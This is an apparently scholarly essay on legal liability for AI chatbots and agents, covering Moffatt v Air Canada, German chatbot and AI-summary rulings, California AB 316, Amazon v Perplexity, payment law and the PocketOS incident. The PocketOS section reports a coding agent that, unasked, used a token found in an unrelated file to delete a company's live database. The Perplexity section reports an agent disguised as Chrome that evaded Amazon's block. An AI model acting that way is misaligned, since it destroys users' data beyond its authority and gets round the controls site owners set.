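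Lord Mance's reasonable-trader test applies equally well to a language model, because it does not depend on how the program arrived at the price. The main objection to the test is uncertainty, since firms need to know whether their trades will stand. B2C2's software had sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. A price 250 times the market rate is an easy case, but other traders' programs were placing sell orders at up to 25 times the market rate that night, and it is hard to say where an obvious error begins. Lord Mance also relied on the fact that B2C2 had actually recognised the error, and he left open what should happen if a trader merely ought to have recognised it.

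The last candidate is the agent's own records. If its log contained a line such as "this buyer is probably a forced sale caused by a fault", a court might treat that as the firm's knowledge, much as it would treat what a human purchasing manager knew. The Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin describes a proposal by the legal scholar Lauren Scholz that would help to justify this. She would treat programs as "constructive agents" of the companies that use them, without making them legal persons. Another scholar, Oliver, replies that working out what a program believed would be difficult, unpredictable and expensive. The text a model writes before it acts is not always a reliable account of why it acted, and the firm whose case the log would damage usually decides how much of it to keep. Gilbert + Tobin also mentions a study in which some shopping agents paid more than the retail price of a phone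 even when they had the correct price, so a fact in an agent's records may not have affected what the agent did.

Oliver would avoid the problem by treating anyone who sets up an AI program to make contracts as offering to deal on whatever terms the program proposes. This is simple, but it would leave little room for relief from even the most obvious error, because the deployer would have accepted every price in advance.

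The records are probably most useful as evidence for Lord Mance's test. They can show that the agent had received the market price of 0.04 before it quoted 10. A court can ask what a reasonable trader with that information would have realised, without deciding whether the agent believed anything. A firm could try to defeat the test by giving its agent less data, so the court would also have to consider information that a reasonable trader would have checked.

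Gilbert + Tobin suggest that UNCITRAL's rule on unexpected actions avoids the question of whether an AI has intentions. The rule avoids that question only for the party whose agent made the error. It still depends on what the other party knew or should have known, and if that party also left the deal to a program, a court must again decide which of the same candidates' knowledge counts.

A language model also changes the position of the party that made the mistake. Quoine failed at common law partly because its software had worked as designed. The hotel's agent, which ordered 10,000 lamps instead of 100, plainly did not do what the hotel intended, and quantity is a term of the contract. The hotel would probably not fail for the same reason as Quoine, but the result would still depend on what the wholesaler knew. The majority would consider the state of mind of whoever programmed the wholesaler's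 ordinary order-taking software. That person was almost certainly not trying to exploit mistakes, so the hotel would lose. On Lord Mance's approach, a reasonable wholesaler who knew the hotel's size and purchase history would have seen the error at once, so the hotel could cancel if the lamps had not yet shipped. An American court could adopt either view, but the American rule requires only that the wholesaler had "reason to know" of the mistake, which fits Lord Mance's approach better.

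## A chatbot's false promise to a customer: Moffatt v Air Canada

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger because the chatbot on its website had misdescribed the airline's refund rules. Quoine and B2C2 were professional traders that had chosen to let software deal for them, but a customer who asks a company's chatbot a question has not made that choice and can lose money by believing the answer.

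Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto, and asked the chatbot about bereavement fares, the airline's discounted fares after a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that passengers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, where the policy excluded requests made after the trip. Moffatt paid C$1,640.36 for flights there and back. An employee had said by telephone that the bereavement fare would be about C$380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee discussed applying after the trip.

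Air Canada refused the refund. After nearly three months of emails, a representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but pointed out that it had linked to the right page. The airline says it also offered a $200 coupon, which Moffatt did not accept.

Christopher Rivers, the tribunal member who decided the case, treated it as negligent misrepresentation, in which a claimant reasonably relies on a carelessly made statement that is inaccurate or misleading. Courts are generally reluctant to compensate pure economic loss, but negligent misrepresentation is an established exception, which makes it unusually useful to customers misinformed by a chatbot. Rivers found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had no reason to think one part of the website more reliable than another, and would not have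 flown at the full fare.

He awarded $650.88 in damages, and interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. Two arithmetic errors made the damages $20 lower than his own figures support.

### The company's own words, or someone else's wrong

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, and did not explain why. Rivers wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called this "a remarkable submission". The famous "separate legal entity" phrase is his paraphrase. The airline's own argument was broader and, if anything, worse, because it would also have excused the airline when a human employee misinformed a customer.

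A company can be liable for what a customer was told because the words are its own, like those on a printed price list. It can also be liable under respondeat superior for an employee's wrong. People often confuse these grounds because they lead to the same result when a human clerk gives bad advice. The results can differ with software because respondeat superior requires a wrongdoer other than the company, and a chatbot cannot be one. Under respondeat superior, a company could also argue that its chatbot worked too independently to resemble an employee, since employers are generally not liable for the wrongs of independent contractors.

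Rivers reasoned that the chatbot's words were the airline's own. He described the chatbot as part of Air Canada's website and thought it made no difference whether information came from a chatbot or a static page. On this view, the chatbot is not a separate party whose independence could excuse the airline, and how freely it composed its answer matters no more than how a brochure with the wrong deadline was printed.

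The chatbot's autonomy doesn't affect whose statement it was, but it can matter to whether the airline was careless. Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, so an airline that had regularly tested its chatbot on the fare rules might have a defence if the chatbot still made a strange error. Air Canada offered no evidence of such testing. Rivers's finding of carelessness is very brief. His main reason for it is that customers should not have to check one page against another, which is a reason why Moffatt's reliance was reasonable, not why Air Canada was careless.

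The decision also carries little formal weight. The Civil Resolution Tribunal handles small claims in British Columbia, and Rivers decided the case from written submissions. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. A party can file the tribunal's order with the Provincial Court and enforce it as an order of that court, but the tribunal's reasoning does not bind any court. The law academic Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it "a low-level decision" that analysed the problem only superficially, though he expected many similar cases.

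Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the ruling an incremental step beyond earlier cases about pre-programmed tools. The ruling may not go beyond them at all, because a person may well have written the chatbot's answer in advance. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, and the conversation took place weeks before the release of ChatGPT.

A much more senior court has since dealt with the autonomy argument properly. The German consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW sued Aesthetify, a beauty clinic whose chatbot had told a user that its two managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. Both are doctors, but neither has completed specialist training. The clinic argued that the chatbot worked autonomously from statistical probabilities, so no human decision lay behind its answers. It also argued that the chatbot's training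 texts contained nothing false about the two men.

In May 2026 the Higher Regional Court of Hamm rejected this. The judges held that the chatbot was a technical means of communication that the clinic controlled. They noted that after the complaint the clinic had easily stopped the false answers by adding an instruction and a keyword filter. Because the chatbot was not a third party, the clinic itself had breached the law against misleading advertising. They added that the clinic would have lost even if liability had required carelessness, because it should have expected patients to ask about its doctors' qualifications. The ruling was not yet final in June, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V. v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), and the clinic had permission to appeal to the Federal Court of Justice.

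### California bars the autonomy defence

California has barred the same argument by statute. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), which the governor approved in October 2025, added a section to the Civil Code that has been in force since 1 January 2026. When a plaintiff alleges that artificial intelligence caused harm, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" it may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

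The definition of artificial intelligence in Public.Law's *Civil Code section 1714.46* covers machine-based systems that infer from their input how to generate output. An AI agent clearly meets it. A chatbot that only retrieves prewritten answers may not, but its owner could hardly claim that it had acted autonomously.

Suppose a Californian booking site's AI agent tells a guest that she can cancel a $900 room for free. She cancels, and the hotel keeps her money. If she sues the site and the AI's developer for negligence, they can no longer use the defense that the agent made up the policy by itself.

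She still has to prove her case, because the statute removes a defence without creating a new ground of liability. It expressly preserves several ways of fighting the claim. The site can dispute causation by showing that she had to cancel anyway because she was ill. It can argue that the error was not foreseeable, meaning a reasonable business would not have anticipated it. It can also argue that the vendor supplied a defective product or that the guest ignored a confirmation email with the correct terms, because under comparative fault a court divides a loss according to each party's share of the blame. The statute refers to the fault of "any other person or entity", so a defendant presumably cannot assign blame to the AI itself.

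Barring companies from arguing that "the AI did it on its own" has a weak point, which is foreseeability. A company may still argue that "nobody could have predicted that the AI would do this", and the two arguments are nearly the same when a system's behaviour is hard to predict. A court could keep them apart by asking whether the general type of error was foreseeable. Anyone who deploys a chatbot knows that chatbots sometimes invent policies, even if nobody could have predicted the particular policy invented. If courts instead ask whether the defendant could have foreseen the exact statement, companies will be able to use much of the barred defence by arguing that the statement was unforeseeable.

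Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify its effect on other defences and evidence, according to a California Legislature analysis. The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce had opposed the bill, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, while the state's federation of labor unions supported it. The law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". That seems right, because careless companies lose an argument that Rivers and the judges in Hamm would have rejected anyway, and the position of careful companies is much the same as before.

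### Google's AI summaries in Germany

Moffatt was a customer of the company whose chatbot was wrong, but the victims in LG München I (2026), a ruling dated 28 May, were two publishing companies about which Google's AI had made false statements to other people. Someone had searched for one publisher's name together with the German word for a scam, a word that Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's "AI Overview", a summary that appears with the search results, began by confirming that the publisher was known for dubious practices. It then linked the publishers to companies with which they had no connection. None of the pages it cited made that link, and the first source listed did not mention the publishers at all.

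German law allows a victim to stop a false and damaging statement without proving fault. But the operator of an ordinary search engine generally has to act only after someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it helps people find what others have written. Google claimed the same protection for its summaries. The Munich Regional Court I refused, holding that the summaries were Google's own content because they contained newly worded evaluations of the results and claims that appeared nowhere else. The judges also considered that the publishers harmed by the summaries could not sue the owners of the cited websites instead, since those owners had never made the false claims.

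Google also argued that users know not to trust AI blindly and can check the links. The judges replied that whoever makes a statement is normally still responsible for it, even if further research could disprove it. They compared the user to someone who reads only the front page of a newspaper. The summary made complete sense by itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to investigate. The judges added that if everyone had to check every link, the feature would lose much of the usefulness Google claimed for it.

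The lack of a warning was one of the court's reasons, but not the main one. A prominent warning would have weakened the comparison with the front page, but Google's AI would still have been found to have invented the connection, and the publishers would still have had no one else to sue.

The ruling is a preliminary injunction backed by fines of up to €250,000 for each breach. It does not award compensation, for which German law would normally require fault. The judges also left open whether Google has to check a summary before anyone complains, because these publishers had complained and Google had not checked. Google told reporters that most of its summaries are accurate and that it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*). No appeal court appears to have ruled yet.

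At least one other court has followed the Munich court. In September the Aachen Regional Court ordered Google to stop attributing another professor's criminal conviction to a doctor (Pfitzer 2026, *Google haftet für den KI-Modus*). Google had twice refused to act on the doctor's complaints. The judges remarked that Google would have discovered the mistake if it had put his objections to its own AI.

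### What a disclaimer can do

Businesses reasonably worry about these rulings because nobody can check every answer a chatbot gives. A company that has to pay for each mistake may replace its chatbot with a few scripted replies or remove it, and customers would then lose the correct answers it could have given them late at night. An obvious compromise is to keep the chatbot and warn people about it. Business Law Today drew this lesson from Moffatt's case and also advised companies to train the system properly.

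A warning is most useful against a claim that depends on reliance, such as negligent misrepresentation. Rivers did not have to consider a warning, but he rejected the argument that Moffatt could have found the right rule elsewhere on the site, even though the chatbot's reply linked to it. Small print saying that AI can make mistakes would probably have helped Air Canada little more than that argument did. A notice beside the answer saying "This assistant cannot approve refunds; check the fare rules before you pay" would have given the airline a much stronger case. Such a notice would also help against a claim that the chatbot had made a binding promise, because a customer who had read it couldn't reasonably believe that the chatbot had the power to approve refunds.

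A company can also put the disclaimer in its contract. Air Canada tried to rely on its tariff, which contains its terms of carriage, but did not give the tribunal a copy of the relevant part, so Rivers rejected the defence as unproven. The case did not settle whether the tariff contained an entire agreement clause, which limits the deal to the written contract, or whether such a clause would survive a consumer's challenge. One of the law academics in an email discussion that included Daly raised both questions.

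Disclaimers give a business much less protection against claims by people who never used the chatbot. The Munich publishers and the Aachen doctor had not agreed to any terms for those searches, and they complained that other people might believe the answers. A business also can't count on the public knowing that AI makes mistakes. Aesthetify made this argument in Hamm, and the judges answered that many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's. They also doubted that the clinic would have installed a chatbot it expected its customers to distrust.

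Correcting the chatbot is often cheaper than defending its answers, as Aesthetify found when it added its filter. But a filter only works for questions somebody has anticipated. Many of the remaining errors will cost a customer a few hundred dollars, and few people will do as Moffatt did and spend 15 months recovering that much.

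## A shopping agent the store shut out: Amazon v Perplexity

Unlike Air Canada's chatbot, which worked for the seller, the agent in *Amazon.com Services v. Perplexity AI* works for the shopper. Amazon wants to keep it out of its store even though Amazon's customers choose to use it. So far the lawsuit has depended on whether the agent's visits to the store count as visits by the customer or by the company that built the agent and runs part of it. The answer also affects who bears the loss when an agent buys the wrong thing.

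Perplexity, an AI company in San Francisco, makes Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent called the Assistant. A customer logged in to Amazon can tell the Assistant to find and buy an item. According to *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026), the browser runs on the customer's own computer and loads Amazon's pages like any other browser. The Assistant takes screenshots of those pages and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

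In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer, Kaba (2025), traced the dispute to November 2024, when an earlier Perplexity service, "Buy with Pro", was placing customers' orders through Amazon accounts that Perplexity managed, which could make returns difficult. Perplexity agreed to stop. In August 2025 Amazon found Comet's agent working inside customers' own accounts while identifying itself as Google Chrome. According to Amazon's complaint, as described in PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon put up a technical barrier on 19 August, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it.

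Amazon's terms require AI agents to identify themselves and keep to the public parts of the site, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026). Kaba also complained that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery option, and that security researchers had shown how attackers could hijack it to steal data. Perplexity replied that Amazon was protecting its own AI tools and its advertising, because agents "don't have eyeballs" for the ads, as Courthouse News' *Amazon wins block against AI-powered shopping assistant* reported. Amazon could easily have wanted to protect both its customers and its own business.

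### The injunction that never took effect

Amazon sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal hacking law, and a similar California statute. Under the CFAA, Amazon has to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorization, obtained information and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. (Intent is harder to show when an agent breaks in without anyone telling it to.)

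In March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have kept Comet's agent out of Amazon accounts until the case ended. She called it a close question, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Her main reason was that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission, but without authorization by Amazon". Perplexity appealed, and the appeals court suspended the order before it took effect.

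On 4 August the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, threw out the injunction. The judges reasoned that only a person can "access" a computer under the CFAA, and that the Assistant is "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so it was the customer who accessed Amazon's computers. Perplexity received screenshots and sent instructions, but the judges did not regard that as access.

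Amazon's best precedent was *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), in which the same court held a company liable for continuing to enter Facebook accounts after Facebook had told it to stop, even though the account holders had given permission. The judges reasoned that a bank could ban someone who arrived with a shotgun, even if a friend had lent that person the key to a safe deposit box. The 2026 panel didn't reject this reasoning, but held that Perplexity, unlike Power Ventures, had not entered at all.

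The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an unclear criminal statute in the defendant's favour. It was concerned that Amazon's theory could make ordinary shoppers criminals for using an agent (McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The appeal concerned only the temporary order, so the case went back to the district court. On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies more on contract law. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon also accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. That accusation could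 matter a great deal if it concerns how Comet communicates with Amazon, because the ruling assumed that Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) notes that more direct contact, or a more autonomous agent, could change the result.

### Whose visit was it?

The argument that the customer is the actor begins with consent. The customer chose the agent, logged in and said what to buy. *Amazon Threatens Perplexity to Back Off from Its Shopping Site*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, quotes Perplexity's public statement that such an agent has "exactly the same permissions you have". In court, Perplexity compared the Assistant to the Safari browser filling in an address at checkout. If a store could forbid such a tool, it might also forbid an ad blocker.

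Amazon replied that the Assistant does much more than a browser, and that Perplexity had described it as behaving like an efficient human shopper. Perplexity had also accused Amazon of denying people the right "to hire labor". That comparison is awkward for Perplexity because a shop can turn away a hired assistant, and an assistant who comes back in disguise is trespassing even if the customer sent them.

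The appeals court called the Assistant a tool, but that does not settle whose tool it is. In the Air Canada and Aesthetify cases, treating the chatbot as a tool made the company responsible because the company was using it to speak to the public. With Comet, the same reasoning favours Perplexity, because the customer is using the tool. Yet Perplexity's servers supply the navigation instructions, and on Amazon's account Perplexity also disguised the agent and evaded the barrier. A customer who asks for a phone charger has done neither. It would be more accurate to treat the purchase as the customer's act and the disguise as Perplexity's. The ruling allows this, since the judges expressly did not decide whether Perplexity could be liable in tort.

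Suppose a faulty update makes 50,000 customers' agents place and cancel the same order all night, costing a store $200,000. If the law treats only the customers as acting, the store would have to sue each of them for $4 over a fault they could neither see nor fix. If the law treats the provider as acting too, the store can sue the one company able to prevent the next failure. But if the provider is liable because it entered without the store's permission, any store can bar its customers' agents by refusing permission.

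Customers may be more exposed than the ruling suggests. The judges noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its terms of service. In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks whether Amazon could now bring claims against the users themselves. Few stores want to sue their customers, but they can easily close accounts. In September Amazon also blocked Muse, an assistant from Meta, and pointed out in a message that "our customers have agreed" to the terms.

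The ruling also gives providers a reason to move software onto the customer's machine. Perplexity used its own Amazon accounts for "Buy with Pro", but it does not use them for Comet. Both services buy things for customers, and the new design does not by itself make a wrong purchase less likely.

### A $900 ticket

Suppose a traveller tells an agent to buy a refundable plane ticket to Denver for under $400, and it buys a non-refundable one for $900. The airline's page showed the price and terms correctly, and nobody hacked anything. If she flies, she has spent at least $500 more than she allowed. If her plans change, she may lose the whole $900.

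The purchase probably binds her, for the same reasons that the order for 10,000 lamps probably bound the hotel. Her case is weaker than the hotel's in one respect, because airlines routinely sell $900 tickets and this one would have no reason to suspect a mistake. But she may be able to cancel if she acts quickly. Under US Department of Transportation rules, an airline selling directly to passengers must either hold a fare for 24 hours without payment or allow free cancellation for 24 hours, if the flight is at least a week away. After that, the airline's own terms apply, and she might get a travel credit or nothing. An agent that reports each purchase immediately could therefore save her more than a lawsuit would.

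She might next ask her bank to reverse the payment. Regulation E, the federal rules on electronic transfers from bank accounts, covers debit cards and can limit a customer's loss from an unauthorized transfer to $50 if she reports it promptly. A transfer is unauthorized only if someone other than the consumer starts it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Her claim fails whether she or the agent's provider is treated as the actor. If the agent is her tool, she started the transfer herself. If the provider is the actor, she gave it her card details, and the official commentary makes a consumer fully liable when someone she gave her card to exceeds their authority. She can stop further liability by telling the bank that the provider may no longer make transfers, but that doesn't recover the $900.

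Regulation Z, which covers credit cards, also caps a cardholder's liability for unauthorized use at $50. But a use is authorized if the person using the card had apparent authority, even without actual authority. In *Martin v. American Express* (1978), a man lent his card to a business associate and told him to charge no more than $500. The associate charged about $5,300, and an Alabama court held the cardholder liable. The traveller's $400 limit, which the airline never saw, would probably not protect her either.

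Different facts can produce a different answer, and the type of card then matters more:

| What went wrong | Debit card | Credit card |
|---|---|---|
| The agent misread her instruction | She bears the loss | She probably bears the loss |
| She had already told the bank or card issuer to stop the agent's payments | The bank bears the loss | Uncertain, because courts have disagreed about the effect of such notice |
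| A criminal hijacked the agent and bought himself a ticket | The bank probably bears most of it, if she reports it promptly | The card issuer probably bears all but $50 |
| The airline wrongly described the ticket as refundable | She has to pursue the airline | She may be able to withhold payment from the card issuer |

The hijacking row is the least certain. Under Regulation E, a consumer's carelessness does not increase her liability, though a bank might argue that the traveller accepted the risk by giving an agent her card.

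These card rules divide losses among customers, banks and merchants, and usually leave out the company whose agent made the mistake. An agent provider that issues its own card or wallet may have some of a bank's duties under Regulation E, including investigating errors, but the test for an unauthorized transfer stays the same.

The traveller could sue the provider for breach of contract, since the agent did not do what she asked. But the provider's terms may leave her with little unless a court finds them unconscionable. Such terms often cap damages at the fees the user has paid, which may be nothing if the agent is free. She would have a better claim if the provider had advertised that its agent respects spending limits. A negligence claim would face the usual obstacle that her loss is purely economic. Few people would hire a lawyer over $500, so in practice she will usually bear the loss.

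### Signed instructions

Part of the traveller's problem is proving what she authorized. The airline and the card issuer see valid card details and a charge for $900, while her instruction is in a chat log on the provider's servers. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, addresses this with mandates, which are digital records of what the customer authorized. Each mandate is signed with a cryptographic key so that others can check who signed it and whether anyone has altered it.

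If the traveller is present at checkout, the airline prepares and signs a list of what it is selling and at what price, and she signs it too. If she signs for a non-refundable $900 ticket, she would have almost no case left. If she leaves the agent to buy later, she first signs an intent mandate stating her conditions, such as a refundable fare under $400. The agent may then buy only a ticket that meets them. A $900 ticket would conflict with her signed instruction, and she would no longer need the provider's log to prove it.

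This evidence is most valuable if the airline received the mandate before taking payment. An airline that had seen her $400 limit could hardly claim it reasonably believed the agent could spend $900. Without apparent authority, the credit card charge could count as unauthorized, and the $50 limit on her liability would apply. With a debit card, she would still have to overcome the commentary on people who exceed their authority, perhaps by arguing that she had used the mandate to tell the bank not to honour larger payments. She would not need that argument if the payment credential did not work above $400.

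A mandate proves what the traveller signed, which may differ from what she wanted. In the first published version of the protocol, the shopping agent writes a plain-language description of the purchase and the customer confirms it. If the agent writes "under $1,400" and the traveller approves without reading, the mandate becomes evidence against her. A signature also can't make a vague instruction precise. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine gives the example of a user who asks for "a good hotel in New York" and gets one that is much more expensive than expected.

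Mandates also require the merchant to know that it is dealing with an agent, so an agent posing as an ordinary Chrome user could not present a mandate. The identification Amazon demands would therefore help customers prove what they authorized, but it would also make their agents easier to block.

### A duty of loyalty

Senator Mark Warner of Virginia has proposed to address both problems by giving registered agents a right of access and making them owe duties to their users. His AI AGENT Act, S. 5051, introduced in July 2026, is pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require large online platforms to let users appoint an agent to shop and manage accounts for them "on the same terms as a user". The earlier discussion draft set the threshold for a large platform at 50 million US customers or subscribers, according to Tech Policy Press' *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray Into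 Agentic AI Regulation*.

In return, an agent could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause reasonably foreseeable harm or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations. Biometric Update's *US senators draft legislation targets privacy safety of AI agents* reports that under the draft, neither terms of service nor the user's consent could waive these duties. Providers would also have to use the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep auditable records. They would register with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal consumer protection agency, which could remove providers that broke the rules.

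A duty of loyalty would help the traveller if the agent chose the $900 ticket because the airline paid its provider a commission. If the agent misread her instruction, she would instead rely on the duties to follow directions and take care. The provider could not waive those duties in its terms, which would remove one of her main obstacles. But Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not settle when an agent can bind its user, or who among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers bears the loss when an agent exceeds its authority. The FTC could seek penalties, but it is unlikely to bring a case over one plane ticket.

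Another objection is that platforms would have to open their systems to software they did not choose, which could give attackers more ways in. The bill partly addresses this by letting platforms impose security conditions and revoke a malicious agent's access, and the FTC would review refusals. Tech Policy Press notes that the technical prerequisites for such access are not yet in place. The bill's limits on using customers' data would also push providers from advertising towards subscriptions, so a loyal agent may cost its users more.

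The bill might not end the dispute over Comet even if Congress passed it. It covers agents that reach a platform through a separate interface, and Davis Wright Tremaine notes that it does not address an agent that controls the user's own browser and deals with the platform as the user.

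## A coding agent that deleted a company's data: PocketOS

An AI agent can also cause a loss without buying or selling anything. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software runs bookings, payments and vehicle records for car-rental businesses. PocketOS used the agent, Cursor supplied it, Anthropic developed its model (Claude Opus 4.6), and Railway hosted the database in the cloud.

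### Nine seconds on a Friday afternoon

According to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, the agent was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. When some login details did not match, it tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, roughly the cloud equivalent of a disk. Nobody had asked it to delete anything. It needed an API token, a kind of password for programs, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token could also delete the volume that held the live data. Railway's API carried out the request without asking for confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds and seemed to destroy every backup except one that was three months old.

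The next morning, people arrived at rental counters to collect cars, and the businesses had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane announced on 27 April that Railway had restored the data, Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database*. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps disaster backups at another site and that the agent's request had made the backups look unavailable. PocketOS and its clients still went through a weekend of disruption and emergency work. Before the recovery, Crane wrote that PocketOS had contacted lawyers, but no lawsuit or compensation payment has come to light.

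Much of the publicity was about the agent's "confession". When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent listed the safety rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only the test system. An explanation written afterwards is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The record of the deletion request is much better evidence, and Railway and Crane agree on what it shows.

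### What each company could have done

All four companies could have made the loss less likely, but at very different costs. The costs below are rough estimates.

| Company | Precaution | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| PocketOS (user) | Keep tokens out of files the agent can read, and keep a daily backup with another company | A few hours' work and perhaps $20 a month |
| Cursor (agent vendor) | Require a person's approval before the agent sends a request that could delete data | Engineering work, and more interruptions for users |
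| Anthropic (model developer) | Train the model to ask before taking irreversible steps | Expensive research, with no guarantee of success |
| Railway (cloud host) | Delay deletions, and offer tokens that cannot delete data | Little for the delay, more for the tokens |

Delaying deletions requested through Railway's API would probably have given the most protection for the effort, since it would have covered every customer. Railway already gave anyone who deleted a volume through its dashboard 48 hours to change their mind. API requests took effect immediately, but Railway extended the delay to them within days of the incident.

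Crane wrote that every Railway token had full powers and that nothing warned him of this. Abdelwahab replied that narrower tokens existed, but conceded that the process for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. A narrower token might not have helped, because those he describes are limited to a workspace, project or environment, not to a type of action. A token for managing the live system's web addresses might still have been able to delete its database.

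The deletion was harder for Cursor to stop because it was an ordinary web request, like the harmless ones that coding agents send all day, and a filter for obviously dangerous commands could easily miss it. The rule the agent quoted in its confession banned destructive commands in git, a tool for tracking changes to code, and did not mention cloud storage. Cursor could require approval for every request to an outside service, but people who have to approve hundreds of steps a day soon stop reading them.

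Anthropic was the furthest of the four from the accident and could not have known what the token could do or what the volume held. But only Anthropic could make every product built on the model more cautious.

### Reasonable care with passwords and backups

American judges sometimes explain negligence with a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand about a barge that broke loose. Leaving out a precaution is careless if its burden (B) is smaller than the probability of the harm (P) multiplied by the size of the loss (L):

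B < P × L

Suppose losing the database for good would cost $200,000 and an independent daily backup costs $240 a year. The backup is worth buying if the chance of losing the data in a year is above 0.12%, or about one in 830. Juries seldom do this calculation, but it shows why a company without a recent backup would struggle to persuade them that it had been careful.

PocketOS has a better excuse for the token than for the backups. By Crane's account, PocketOS gave the agent a task in the test system, and the agent reached the live system with a token whose powers PocketOS did not know. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* instead blamed the loss partly on a decision to give the agent access to the live system. Even on Crane's account, a careful company would have checked what the agent could reach. *Empty Pockets*, published by the software site The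 Daily WTF, also criticised PocketOS for where it stored the token. On the backups, Crane himself quotes a warning in Railway's documentation that wiping a volume deletes all of its backups.

The case against Railway rests on its dashboard, which gave people 48 hours to undo a deletion. This showed that Railway knew about the risk and had an easy way to reduce it. (American courts generally don't accept a later repair as proof of negligence, but this safeguard existed before the accident.) Railway can answer that its customers' automated systems had always relied on the API to carry out their requests. That answer is weaker because Railway was inviting AI agents onto its platform. According to Crane, it had promoted its connection for agents only the day before the accident.

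All of the companies would also struggle to call the accident unforeseeable. Crane lists several earlier ones, including a case in December 2025 in which a Cursor agent deleted files after the user had typed an instruction not to run anything. More have followed. In September, Fadilpašić (2026) reported in *'I broke something'* that another coding agent had deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. Later accidents aren't evidence of what PocketOS or Railway should have expected in April, but because of them the next company will have a poor defence if it claims it didn't know the risk.

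California's AB 316 would stop the companies from blaming the agent's autonomy, but they could still blame each other. The result could depend on which state's law applies. If a jury found PocketOS 60% responsible for a $200,000 loss, it could still recover $80,000 under California's rule. Under Texas law, which Cursor's terms select, a claimant who is more than 50% responsible recovers nothing.

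### Lost data as a purely economic loss

Product liability might look more promising, because for some defects PocketOS would not have to prove carelessness. It would first have to show that what failed was a product. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, defines products mainly as tangible goods, and courts have often treated software as a service, though this is changing. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims over the Character.AI chatbot app proceed to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. Cursor resembles a product more than Railway does, because customers install Cursor on their computers, while Railway runs computers for its customers.

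The rule on pure economic loss is a bigger obstacle, because a rental business that turns customers away loses income without anyone being hurt or any of its cars being damaged. PocketOS could argue that its database was property and that the agent destroyed it. American courts have disagreed about whether lost data counts as physical damage, mostly in disputes over insurance policies. If PocketOS won that argument, it might recover the cost of restoring the data and some of the resulting lost income.

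The rental firms had no contract with Railway, but the rule applies between strangers too. In 2019 the California Supreme Court used it to deny compensation to businesses that had lost customers when a gas leak drove thousands of residents out of a Los Angeles neighbourhood. If Railway had to compensate a rental firm for lost bookings, a hotel whose guest never got a car could ask for compensation too.

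California makes an exception where the parties have a special relationship. In 1979 its supreme court allowed a restaurant to sue a builder for taking too long to renovate the premises, although the builder's contract was with the landlord. The rental firms could cite this case, but Railway had presumably never heard of them, whereas the builder knew whose business it was disrupting.

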